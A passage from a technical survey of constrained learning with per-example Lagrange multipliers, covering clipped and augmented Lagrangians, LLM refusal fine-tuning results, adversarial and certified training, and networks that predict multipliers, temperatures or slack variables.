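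If small values are extremely rare, with probability $e^{-1/x}$ of a value falling below a small $x$, the smallest of 1,000 points is about 0.14 and the objective is off by 0.27. With a million points, the error is still 0.14.

The multipliers show why. Only the smallest point has a nonzero multiplier. When the constraint terms are averaged over $N$ points, this multiplier is about $2N(1 - \theta)$, or roughly 2,000 for 1,000 uniform points. It grows with the dataset because the solution depends entirely on a region with almost no probability. Boero and colleagues interpret a multiplier as the sensitivity of the solution to a region divided by the region's probability. A large multiplier is therefore a sign that the solution depends on examples that a new sample might not contain.

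They prove that if no multiplier in the ideal, infinite-data problem exceeds $\gamma$, then the optimal values of the dual problem on the sample and on the full distribution differ by at most

$$2\zeta_0 + \gamma\zeta$$

with high probability. Here $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ bound the gap between training and population averages for the objective and the constraint loss, and both shrink as the dataset grows.

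When the multipliers have no such bound, training can clip each one to the range from 0 to $\gamma$. This amounts to adding slack $u_i$ with a linear penalty, $\gamma u_i$, where Feasible Learning uses a squared penalty. The Lagrangian then contains $(\gamma - \lambda_i)u_i$. If $\lambda_i$ is below $\gamma$, the best slack is zero and the original limit applies. If $\lambda_i$ were above $\gamma$, adding slack would always lower the Lagrangian, so the dual problem excludes such values. Only examples whose multipliers reach $\gamma$ can have slack, which is why Boero and colleagues call the relaxation sparse. The soft-margin support vector machine uses the same linear penalty.

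A low cap loosens the constraints a lot. In the one-weight problem with uniform $x$, the best $\theta$ under a cap of $\gamma$ is $2/(2 + \gamma)$. A cap of 8 gives $\theta = 0.2$, which violates the constraint for 20% of the population. Reducing that to 1% requires a cap of 198.

Clipping also has an equivalent objective that needs no multipliers. It is the average loss plus $\gamma$ times the average of $\max(0, \ell_i - c)$, where $c$ is a limit on the loss. Apart from constants, this resembles the CVaR objective with a threshold chosen by hand.

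Boero and colleagues tested clipping on a classifier that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a programming task. The tasks came from two collections, MBPP and the much less common HumanEval. Without clipping, training gave the HumanEval examples larger multipliers, as the theory predicts. Compared with nominal training, the clipped version with $\gamma = 1$ raised HumanEval accuracy by 10.0% in relative terms and lowered MBPP accuracy by 0.7%. The MBPP loss rose by 41%, but mostly on examples the classifier still got right.

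### Fine-tuning language models with a limit per prompt

For neural networks, even the best multipliers may not lead to a model that meets the limits. Suppose there are only two candidate models and each example's loss is limited to 1. Model A has losses of 0 and 2 on two examples, and model B has losses of 2 and 0, so neither meets both limits. But with equal multipliers, both have a Lagrangian of zero, the same as a model with losses of exactly 1 and 1. No other multipliers do better, so solving the dual problem doesn't reveal that the limits can't be met.

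An even mixture of A and B would meet the limits on average. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, describe the general problem, which is that without convexity the dual solution determines only constraint values averaged over several near-optimal models, while training has to return one model. Boero and colleagues' guarantee for training neural networks through the dual has a similar gap. It establishes that a good solution exists among the Lagrangian's minimizers, but not that training will find it.

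Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, use an augmented Lagrangian to reduce this problem. It replaces each term $\lambda_i(\ell_i - \epsilon)$ with

$$\mu\,\max\Big(0,\; \ell_i - \epsilon + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\mu}\Big)^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed positive number. With $\mu = 1$ and multipliers of zero, models A and B both score 1, while any model that meets both limits scores 0. The weight of example $i$ in the gradient becomes $\max(0,\, \lambda_i + 2\mu(\ell_i - \epsilon))$, which combines its stored history with its current loss. This also reduces overshoot. If the third update in the worked example had used $\mu = 0.1$, the second example's weight would have been 0.183 instead of 0.278, and $\theta$ would have stopped at 1.17, within both limits.

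One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests. The objective kept the model close to its starting point on ordinary instructions, while the constraints required a high probability of refusal on every harmful prompt and a low one on every safe prompt. The experiment compared this approach with SafeDPO, which trains on pairs of answers, and with a single limit on the average. The table gives percentages. The win rate compares the model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of the starting model, so 50% means equal quality.

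| Training | Refusals, harmful prompts | Harmless answers, second dataset | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0 | 29.9 | 50.0 |
| SafeDPO, strongest setting | 74.7 | 78.6 | 15.7 |
| Average limit, strict | 100.0 | 96.4 | 41.2 |
| Limit per prompt | 99.8 | 96.6 | 45.0 |
| Average limit, looser | 70.0 | 88.0 | 44.2 |
| Limit per prompt with slack | 73.0 | 76.6 | 46.8 |

When the model refused almost everything it was meant to refuse, separate limits kept it more useful than a strict average limit did. Neither method was clearly better at the looser settings, because the average limit gave more harmless answers on the second dataset while the separate limits gave a higher win rate. The refusal column counts an answer as a refusal only if it begins with one of a few stock phrases.

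The second task was to rank search results so that short passages come first, provided the correct passage outscores each of nine others by a set margin. The average violation among the worst 5% of test cases was 2.4 with separate limits and 120 with an average limit. In the third task, small models had to decide when to call a software tool. Separate limits reduced made-up answers to 0.2% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 3.4% for SimPO, a preference-training method. CPO, another such method, scored slightly higher on average across the types of decision (80.1 against 78.5).

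The quadratic term made the multiplier step size much easier to choose. On the ranking task, the standard Lagrangian's ranking score fell from 0.711 to 0.488 as the step size decreased from 1 to 0.001. The augmented version's score stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. Varying $\mu$ from 1 to 1,000 hardly affected the score.

An epoch of the ranking task took 910 seconds with separate limits and 942 seconds with ordinary training. The times with separate limits had a standard deviation of 175 seconds, so the comparison rules out a large slowdown but not one of a few percent. Hounie and colleagues note that the multipliers can stay outside GPU memory, since each step needs only those for the examples in its batch, and that a multiplier takes up far less space than the text of an example.

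They also report two failures. On one safety dataset, separate limits changed the distribution of training losses but left the test losses almost the same. On a set of preference pairs, the model ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than one trained with SimPO, but no more test pairs.

### Constraints against fixed penalties

A simpler way to discourage large losses or other violations is to add them to the objective with a fixed coefficient. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue against this when a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is that sometimes no coefficient works. For example, consider minimizing $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$. The solution is $x = \pi/6$, where the objective is about 0.87. Minimizing $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $x = \pi/2$ for any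 $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and $x = 0$ for any $c$ above 1, which is stricter than necessary. The Lagrangian method finds the right solution, but only with a PI controller and enough damping.

Their second reason is that a limit states the desired result directly, whereas finding the penalty coefficient that produces it can take many training runs. In one experiment, getting a network with half its weights equal to zero took seven runs with a penalty, while a constrained method can do it in one. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) add in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* that classical theory guarantees generalization for the sum of the objective and the penalty, but not for the requirement itself. A stated limit also helps with accountability, because raising it is a visible change, while lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning.

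Rahimi and colleagues object that an augmented Lagrangian brings back a coefficient to tune and can make the problem ill-conditioned, although changing that coefficient had little effect in the ranking experiment. The position paper acknowledges that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a model that meets a limit in training may violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues also found that choosing how heavily to penalize slack in Feasible Learning may take extensive tuning.

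The kind of penalty matters a great deal for per-example limits. In the ranking task, the fixed penalty was linear, so it kept falling as examples moved further inside the limit. With the largest coefficient, the average example beat the required margin by 185 points, yet the worst 5% still missed it by 21. A clamped penalty stops falling once an example meets the limit, and would have been a stronger baseline. The position paper exempts clamped penalties from its criticism because they penalize only violations. The case for constraints over linear penalties is therefore strong, but only a few experiments so far support stored multipliers over a well-tuned clamped loss.

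### Limits on worst-case losses

The simplest way to apply these methods to changed inputs is to limit each example's worst-case loss:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{U}} \ell(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i) \le \epsilon.$$

This is still one constraint per example, so one stored multiplier is enough. The code finds a harmful change with PGD, updates the multiplier using the resulting loss, and takes the weighted gradient step on the changed input. In the earlier example, the worst change lowers a linear classifier's margin from 1.2 to 0.9, which gives a hinge loss of 0.1. This exceeds a limit of 0.05, so the multiplier rises, but using the unchanged input's loss of zero would make it fall.

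The multiplier adds almost no overhead here, but the search takes as long as in ordinary adversarial training. A weak search can also make an example appear to meet its limit when it doesn't. Replacing the PGD loss with a certified upper bound avoids this, because a training example whose bound is within its limit is guaranteed to meet that limit.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) connect constrained learning to adversarial training more directly in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*. They rewrite the usual min-max problem as

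$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i) \le t_i \;\text{ for every } \delta \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The problem is called semi-infinite because, for a given dataset, it has finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints. Each permitted change to example $i$ now has its own multiplier, $\lambda_i(\delta)$. Since $t_i$ can take any value, the Lagrangian has a finite minimum only if the multipliers for each example sum to 1. These multipliers therefore form a probability distribution over changes, and the training loss becomes the average loss under that distribution.

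If an example has two permitted changes, with losses of 0.7 and 1.2, the best multipliers are 0 and 1, which give the worst-case loss of 1.2. Equal multipliers give 0.95. Imperfect multipliers underestimate the worst case, as an imperfect PGD search does. PGD is the special case in which one change has a multiplier of 1 and all others have 0.

A table cannot hold a multiplier for every change in a continuous set, so Robey and colleagues sample new changes for each batch, using gradient steps with added random noise. Their algorithm stores only one multiplier for the whole dataset. This multiplier enforces a limit on the average loss on unchanged inputs while training lowers the adversarial loss.

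## Predicting the per-example variables with a second network

A stored table of per-example variables grows with the dataset and has no row for a new example. Amortization replaces the table with a second network that takes an example as input and outputs its variables. Only the network's weights need to be stored, however many examples there are, and one forward pass computes the variables for a new example.

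Predicting the variables with a network avoids the problems that random crops and streaming data cause for tables. An update for one example also changes the predictions for similar examples outside the batch, which may or may not help them. But a network rarely outputs exactly the best values. Depending on the problem, an imprecise prediction either loosens a bound or lets the trained model break a constraint.

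### Decision rules

Robust optimization has used a similar idea since 2004. In adjustable robust optimization, some decisions can wait until the uncertain data arrive. An electricity company, for example, must decide today which plants to build but can set their output each day after seeing the demand $a$. The later decision is a function $y(a)$, and finding the best function is intractable in general. Aharon Ben-Tal, Alexander Goryashko, Elana Guslitzer and Arkadi Nemirovski proposed restricting it to a simple formula, or decision rule, such as $y(a) = y_0 + y_1 a$. For the later decision, the solver then optimizes only the coefficients.

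Suppose $a$ is between $-1$ and 1, and $y(a)$ must be at least $|a|$. The smallest function that satisfies this is $|a|$. An affine rule must be at least 1 at both ends, so its value at $a = 0$, which is $y_0$, must also be at least 1, even though zero would be enough there. The rule is still safe because the solver enforces the requirement for every $a$.

A network that predicts per-example variables is a decision rule with many more coefficients, and the example takes the place of $a$. If the network could represent any function, nothing would be lost. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Roger Wets proved that, under mild conditions,

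$$\min_{v(\cdot)} M\big[F(x, v(x))\big] = M\big[\min_v F(x, v)\big],$$

where $M$ is the average over the data and $v(\cdot)$ can be any function of the example. A real network can represent only some functions, so its minimum is usually higher. If $F$ is a dual bound, the result is a looser bound that still holds.

For limits on the loss, the error is in the opposite direction. Training maximizes over their multipliers, so a restricted network gives a maximum that is too low. Training then underestimates the penalty for breaking some of the limits, and the finished model may break them. A network that predicted the worst change to each input, instead of PGD, would also give a maximum that is too low.

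### Predictor-verifier training

Dvijotham and colleagues applied amortization to certified training in 2018. Their predictor is an ordinary classifier. A second network, the verifier, takes the predictor's activations and the correct label and outputs the multipliers for the dual bound that assigns a multiplier to each layer's equations.

Because these multipliers have no constraints, every output of the verifier gives a valid bound. In the earlier network with two hidden units, the best multipliers gave the true worst gap of $-0.5$, and setting both to zero, which is the same as using interval bounds, gave 1. An untrained verifier might output 1 and 1, for a bound of 4. This is looser than the 1 we get without a verifier, but it is still valid, so even a badly trained verifier can't certify an image that isn't robust.

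Dvijotham and colleagues note that a network's outputs are approximate, so it could not produce multipliers that had to satisfy constraints. But some constraints are easy to build into the output. A sigmoid keeps a predicted slope between 0 and 1, and in the budget-set example a network could predict only $t$, with $r_j$ computed as $\max(0, |w_j| - t)$.

Both networks train on one loss. Write $\zeta$ for the bound that the verifier's multipliers give. The loss for one example is

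$$(1 - \kappa)\,\ell(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\, h(\zeta),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the bound. (The printed formula uses $\log(1 + \zeta)$, which is undefined for bounds of $-1$ or less, so the code probably used something like $\log(1 + e^\zeta)$.) Gradient steps on the verifier's weights tighten the bound, and steps on the predictor's weights make the predictor easier to verify. For MNIST and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the chosen $\kappa$ was 1, so the ordinary loss dropped out and the predictor trained on the bound alone. As in interval training, the radius had to grow gradually, here over the first half of training.

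Predicting the multipliers takes much less memory than storing them. The predictor's first convolution outputs roughly 12,000 numbers per MNIST image, so a table with one multiplier for each number for every training image would have more than 700 million entries. The verifier layer that outputs these multipliers has about 2.5 million weights.

Dvijotham and colleagues compared three verifiers. The constant verifier always outputs zeros. The direct verifier predicts each layer's multipliers from that layer's input and the label, using one hidden layer of 200 units. The backward-forward verifier uses the structure of the dual problem, where each term involves the multipliers of at most two adjacent layers. Dynamic programming could in principle solve this problem by working back from the last layer and then forward again, and the verifier uses small networks to imitate those two passes.

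The table gives clean error followed by verified error, both in percent. Verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy. All these runs used $\kappa = 1$ and took the bound directly from the verifier's output.

| Verifier | MNIST, radius 0.1 | SVHN, radius 0.01 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (zeros) | 1.29 / 5.00 | 24.80 / 45.92 | 60.12 / 72.21 |
| Direct | 1.20 / 4.44 | 22.50 / 42.93 | 59.38 / 70.79 |
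| Backward-forward | 1.28 / 4.72 | 16.59 / 41.52 | 58.89 / 71.36 |

Predictor-verifier training reduced verified error on MNIST to 4.44%, from 5.82% with Wong and Kolter's relaxation. The constant verifier accounts for 0.82 percentage points of that improvement. Learning the multipliers added only 0.56, or 56 of the 10,000 test images. The learned verifier helped most clearly on SVHN, where the backward-forward design cut clean error by a third.

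Training was also much faster, taking 6 minutes to match the MNIST result that had taken Wong and Kolter 5 hours. Dvijotham and colleagues put the speedup at about 25 times after allowing for Wong and Kolter's slightly weaker GPU. The best MNIST result took 20 minutes.

The approach did not last in certified training. Later in 2018, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues dropped the verifier and trained on interval bounds alone. With a larger network, they certified 32.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 8/255, compared with 26.7% for predictor-verifier training at a slightly smaller radius. None of the four methods in Kaulen and colleagues' 2026 comparison has a learned verifier. One likely reason is that, at large radii, interval training makes multipliers of zero nearly optimal, so a verifier has little left to improve.

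### A temperature for every example

Contrastive learning offers a case where predicted variables did better than stored ones. CLIP, for example, learns to give an image a higher similarity score with its own caption than with other captions. For one image, let $h_j$ be the score of wrong caption $j$ minus the score of the right caption. The usual loss is, up to a constant,

$$\tau \log M\big[e^{h/\tau}\big],$$

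where $M$ averages over the wrong captions and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. This is the KL-penalized objective from distributionally robust optimization. The adversary reweights the wrong captions, and a low temperature lets it concentrate on the ones that are hardest to tell from the right one.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Semantics are Created Equal*, replace the penalty with a limit $\rho$ on the KL divergence. Duality turns each image's loss into

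$$\min_{\tau \ge \tau_0}\; \tau \log M\big[e^{h/\tau}\big] + \tau\rho,$$

where $\tau_0$ is a small positive floor. The temperature is now the multiplier of the limit (plus $\tau_0$), and every image has its own. Suppose an image has two wrong captions with $h = 0$ and $h = -1$, and $\rho = 0.193$. The adversary gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the robust loss is $-0.2$, and the formula reaches this value at $\tau = 0.72$. A temperature of 0.3 gives $-0.14$ and a temperature of 2 gives $-0.05$. Both are valid upper bounds.

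A picture of a kitten in a basket resembles many others, so many of their captions fit it almost as well as its own. The adversary's weights concentrate on these captions, the limit binds, and the temperature rises, so training pushes the picture less strongly away from captions that may describe it correctly. For a picture of a bridge's architectural details, the learned temperature was 0.006, below the single value of 0.01 that CLIP learned for all images.

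Their algorithm, iSogCLR, stores the temperatures. It also keeps a running estimate of the average inside each logarithm, because a minibatch contains only a few of the wrong captions. They put the added memory at 7.63 MB per million examples and say this is rarely a concern.

A year later, *To Cool or not to Cool?* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless listed memory among the reasons to replace the table with a network, TempNet. Its other reasons are more convincing. Over 30 epochs, a stored temperature gets 30 updates, while a network trained in batches of 512 on the same 2.85 million image-caption pairs gets about 167,000. Separate temperatures can also overfit to wrong captions, and new examples have no stored temperature.

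TempNet compares the embedding CLIP has already computed with a few hundred learned prototypes, then pools the scores using a formula modeled on the equation for the best temperature. A final sigmoid keeps the output within the permitted range, so the predicted temperatures give an upper bound on the robust loss. A TempNet has about 130,000 weights, compared with 5.7 million stored temperatures for these pairs.

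The table compares CLIP models trained on the same pairs. Retrieval is the percentage of searches that rank the right item first. Zero-shot accuracy is the percentage of images the model classifies correctly without training on the classes.

| Method | Temperature | Image retrieval, Flickr30K | Text retrieval, Flickr30K | Zero-shot, ImageNet | Zero-shot, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | One, learned | 40.98 | 50.90 | 36.27 | 60.63 |
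| SogCLR | One, tuned by hand | 43.32 | 57.18 | 37.46 | 61.09 |
| iSogCLR | Stored per example | 44.36 | 60.20 | 40.72 | 58.91 |
| TempNet | Predicted | 46.17 | 62.51 | 42.28 | 61.77 |

The standard deviations over three runs were below 0.3, so TempNet's lead over iSogCLR is unlikely to be due to chance. TempNet also lost less retrieval accuracy when the researchers corrupted 5% to 15% of the captions.

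In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, training with TempNet worked slightly better than training with exact temperatures, even though the exact temperatures give a tighter bound. Newton's method can find each exact temperature because a language model computes a score for every possible next token. Perplexity on Wikitext (a measure of prediction error) was 47.3 with TempNet, 49.1 with exact temperatures and 49.9 with ordinary training. Average accuracy on reasoning questions was 32.2% with TempNet and 31.8% with exact temperatures, a difference well within the noise. The network probably helps by acting as a regularizer, since it has to give similar contexts similar temperatures.

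TempNet still needs iSogCLR's running estimates, so it removes only part of the table. Wei, Lin and Yang (2025), in *NeuCLIP*, replace those too. The theoretical error of the running estimates grows with the dataset size divided by the batch size, because each estimate changes only when its example comes up. Training a network to match the averages directly runs into a circular problem, since the training target is the very quantity that is hard to estimate. Wei and colleagues avoid it with the identity

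$$\log u = \min_\alpha \big\{ e^{-\alpha} u + \alpha - 1 \big\}.$$

For $u = 2$, the logarithm is 0.693. Predicting $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.736 and predicting $\alpha = 0$ gives 1, so a poor prediction again only loosens the bound. Because the expression is linear in $u$, a minibatch average can replace $u$ without the bias it would cause inside a logarithm. The second network predicts $\alpha$ for every image and caption, and trains on the same loss as the encoders. Wei and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on datasets of millions to billions of pairs. To keep up with the changing encoders, they had to update this network several times per step and periodically reset its weights from fresh embeddings.

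### Why a small multiplier network enforces averages

Predicting the multipliers for limits on the loss is riskier. In the earlier example, where a single prediction $\theta$ must have a squared error of at most 1.5 on both targets, 0 and 2, any $\theta$ between 0.78 and 1.22 works. Now suppose the multiplier network is so small that it outputs the same $\lambda$ for every example. The constraint part of the Lagrangian becomes

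$$\lambda\,\big[(\ell_1 - 1.5) + (\ell_2 - 1.5)\big],$$

which only penalizes an average loss above 1.5. The model can then choose any $\theta$ from 0.29 to 1.71. At 0.29, the losses are 0.09 and 2.91, so the second example is at almost twice its limit and no multiplier the network can output will correct it.

A somewhat larger network enforces several averages. If its output is a weighted sum of nonnegative features of the example, with nonnegative weights, then for each feature, training enforces an average of the violations weighted by that feature. With one feature per class, for instance, training enforces the limit on average within each class.

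Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) introduced such networks in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* for problems like fair ranking, where every search query in the training set can add a constraint. They describe each constraint by a list of features and learn a model that maps the features to a multiplier. They found that a model with too few parameters in effect enforces averaged constraints instead of the individual ones.

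Sharing a single multiplier is less harmful if only violations count. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes methods that use one multiplier for each type of constraint and raise it in proportion to the average violation. An example that meets its limit adds zero to that average rather than a negative number, so it can't offset another example's violation. But the multiplier can then only rise, and it must grow large enough for the hardest example, which makes it a fixed penalty with an automatically chosen coefficient.

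### Learned multipliers in practice

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues had already defined the multiplier as a function $\lambda(z)$ of the example $z$. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Samples Importance*, train a network to represent that function. Each round has three steps:

1. Update the model's weights on the augmented Lagrangian, using the network's current multipliers.
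2. For each training example, add a multiple of its violation to its predicted multiplier, and clip the result to the range from 0 to a cap $\Gamma$.
3. Train the multiplier network for a few steps to output these new values.

The new values are only temporary regression targets, so nothing per example carries over to the next round.

Their guarantee shows what the network adds to the error. For the ordinary Lagrangian, with high probability, the optimal value of the dual problem that training solves differs from the ideal one by at most

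$$B\nu + \zeta_0 + \Gamma\zeta.$$

The last two terms are the sampling errors of the objective and the constraint loss, which also appear when the multipliers are stored. The first term comes from predicting the multipliers with a network. Here $B$ is the largest possible size of the constraint loss, and $\nu$ is the average distance between the ideal multipliers and the closest ones the network can represent. $\nu$ is large when the network is too small to distinguish between examples.

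The average violation of the trained model depends on the square root of this difference, so where $\nu$ dominates, halving the violation requires a network four times as accurate. This result assumes convex losses, a nearly convex model class, a model that meets every limit with room to spare, and an exact solution to the dual problem. It bounds only the average violation, so individual examples may exceed their limits by more.

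One experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to forget 400 questions and answers about fictitious authors without changing its other answers. The model met the forgetting constraints on nearly all 400 examples with either learned or stored multipliers. On the text it was supposed to retain, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.084 with learned multipliers and 0.106 with stored ones. Four constraints per example require a table of only 1,600 multipliers, so memory was not an issue here.

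The results on electric power were less favorable. The task is to set the output of six generators so that a grid with 30 connection points meets demand at the lowest cost without exceeding its physical limits. A table of multipliers has 3.36 million entries, 420 for each of 8,000 demand patterns. The stored-multiplier results in the comparison below come from an earlier paper.

| Average over test cases | Learned | Stored |
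|---|---|---|
| Cost relative to the optimum | −3.63% | +0.18% |
| Mean violation | 2.70% | 0.49% |
| Largest violation in a case | 6.26% | 1.83% |
| Reactive power violation | 5.68% | 0.69% |
| Line flow violation, two ends of a line | 4.90%, 2.49% | 0.68%, 0.15% |
| Voltage violation | 0.12% | 0.74% |

The learned version's mean violation is more than five times the stored version's, although Boero and colleagues call the learned version competitive and its violations similar in scale. The stored version had the larger maximum violation, 19.94% against 15.80%. The learned version's negative cost gap shouldn't count as a success, because a plan that meets every constraint can't cost less than the true optimum. The saving almost certainly comes from the violations. Overloaded lines, for example, let cheap generators serve demand that would otherwise need expensive ones. The problem is nonconvex,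 so the reference solution might not be the true optimum, but that is a less likely explanation for a gap of 3.63%. A fairer test would loosen the stored version's limits until its violations matched the learned version's, and then compare costs.

The network is also meant to provide multipliers for new examples. Boero and colleagues compared its predictions on unseen examples with multipliers from a separate run that stored them. In the table, a constraint is active if it affects the solution. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random active constraint above a random inactive one, so guessing would give 0.5.

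| Task | Active constraints | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.47% | 0.923 | 0.277 |
| Power flow | 5.13% | 0.877 | 0.324 |
| Unlearning | 80.00% | 0.713 | −0.048 |
| Predicting whether AI agents solve a task | 54.08% | 0.935 | 0.211 |

The network is good at finding which constraints matter but much worse at ranking them all. On the unlearning task, its ranking was no better than random even though the trained model was good, so a good model doesn't prove that the multipliers are accurate.

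Accurate predictions can show which new examples would raise the objective most if added. On MNIST, Boero and colleagues picked groups of unseen images, added their constraints and re-solved the problem. The objective rose more for groups with larger predicted multipliers. A clear zero had small multipliers, while a seven that looked like a one had a large multiplier for the constraint separating those two classes.

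Predicting the multipliers with a network doesn't always save memory. For the agent task, predictions kept improving until the multiplier network had about 10 million weights, roughly 400 times the 24,489 multipliers it replaced. Larger networks also generalized somewhat worse to new examples, but their better fit outweighed this.

### Predicting a margin instead of a multiplier

Even a flexible multiplier network can leave constraints violated, because a multiplier falls to zero once its constraint holds. The constraint then has no effect on the gradient, and the rest of the loss can push the model back over the limit. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) observed this drift in networks required to be increasing or convex.

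Their second network predicts the margin by which the model should satisfy each constraint. They call this margin a slack variable, although in a support vector machine, slack measures how far a constraint is violated. The prediction is always positive, and training penalizes the squared difference between the predicted margin and the model's actual margin. If the actual margin is 0.3 and the prediction is 0.4, the penalty still produces a gradient for the model, even though the model already satisfies the constraint.

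In one test, the model had to fit surfaces of option prices without allowing arbitrage, or riskless profit. Learned multipliers left violations at 0.12% of the tested points on the training surfaces, and a simple penalty left them at 0.06%. The slack network left none and fitted the data best. Multipliers stored for each point also led to violations on a one-dimensional problem, so amortization was not the only cause. On that problem, 27 of 100 runs with an augmented Lagrangian ended with violations, compared with none for the slack network.

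An inaccurate slack network can still let the model violate a constraint, and the tests checked only a finite set of points. For convex functions of four or five variables, every run with a slack network had violations. The slack network's size also needs tuning. A network that is too small restricts the shapes that the model can learn. In the one-dimensional problem, a slack network of one common type with 256 units per layer collapsed to outputs near zero, and the main model became almost constant, meeting every constraint but no longer fitting the data.
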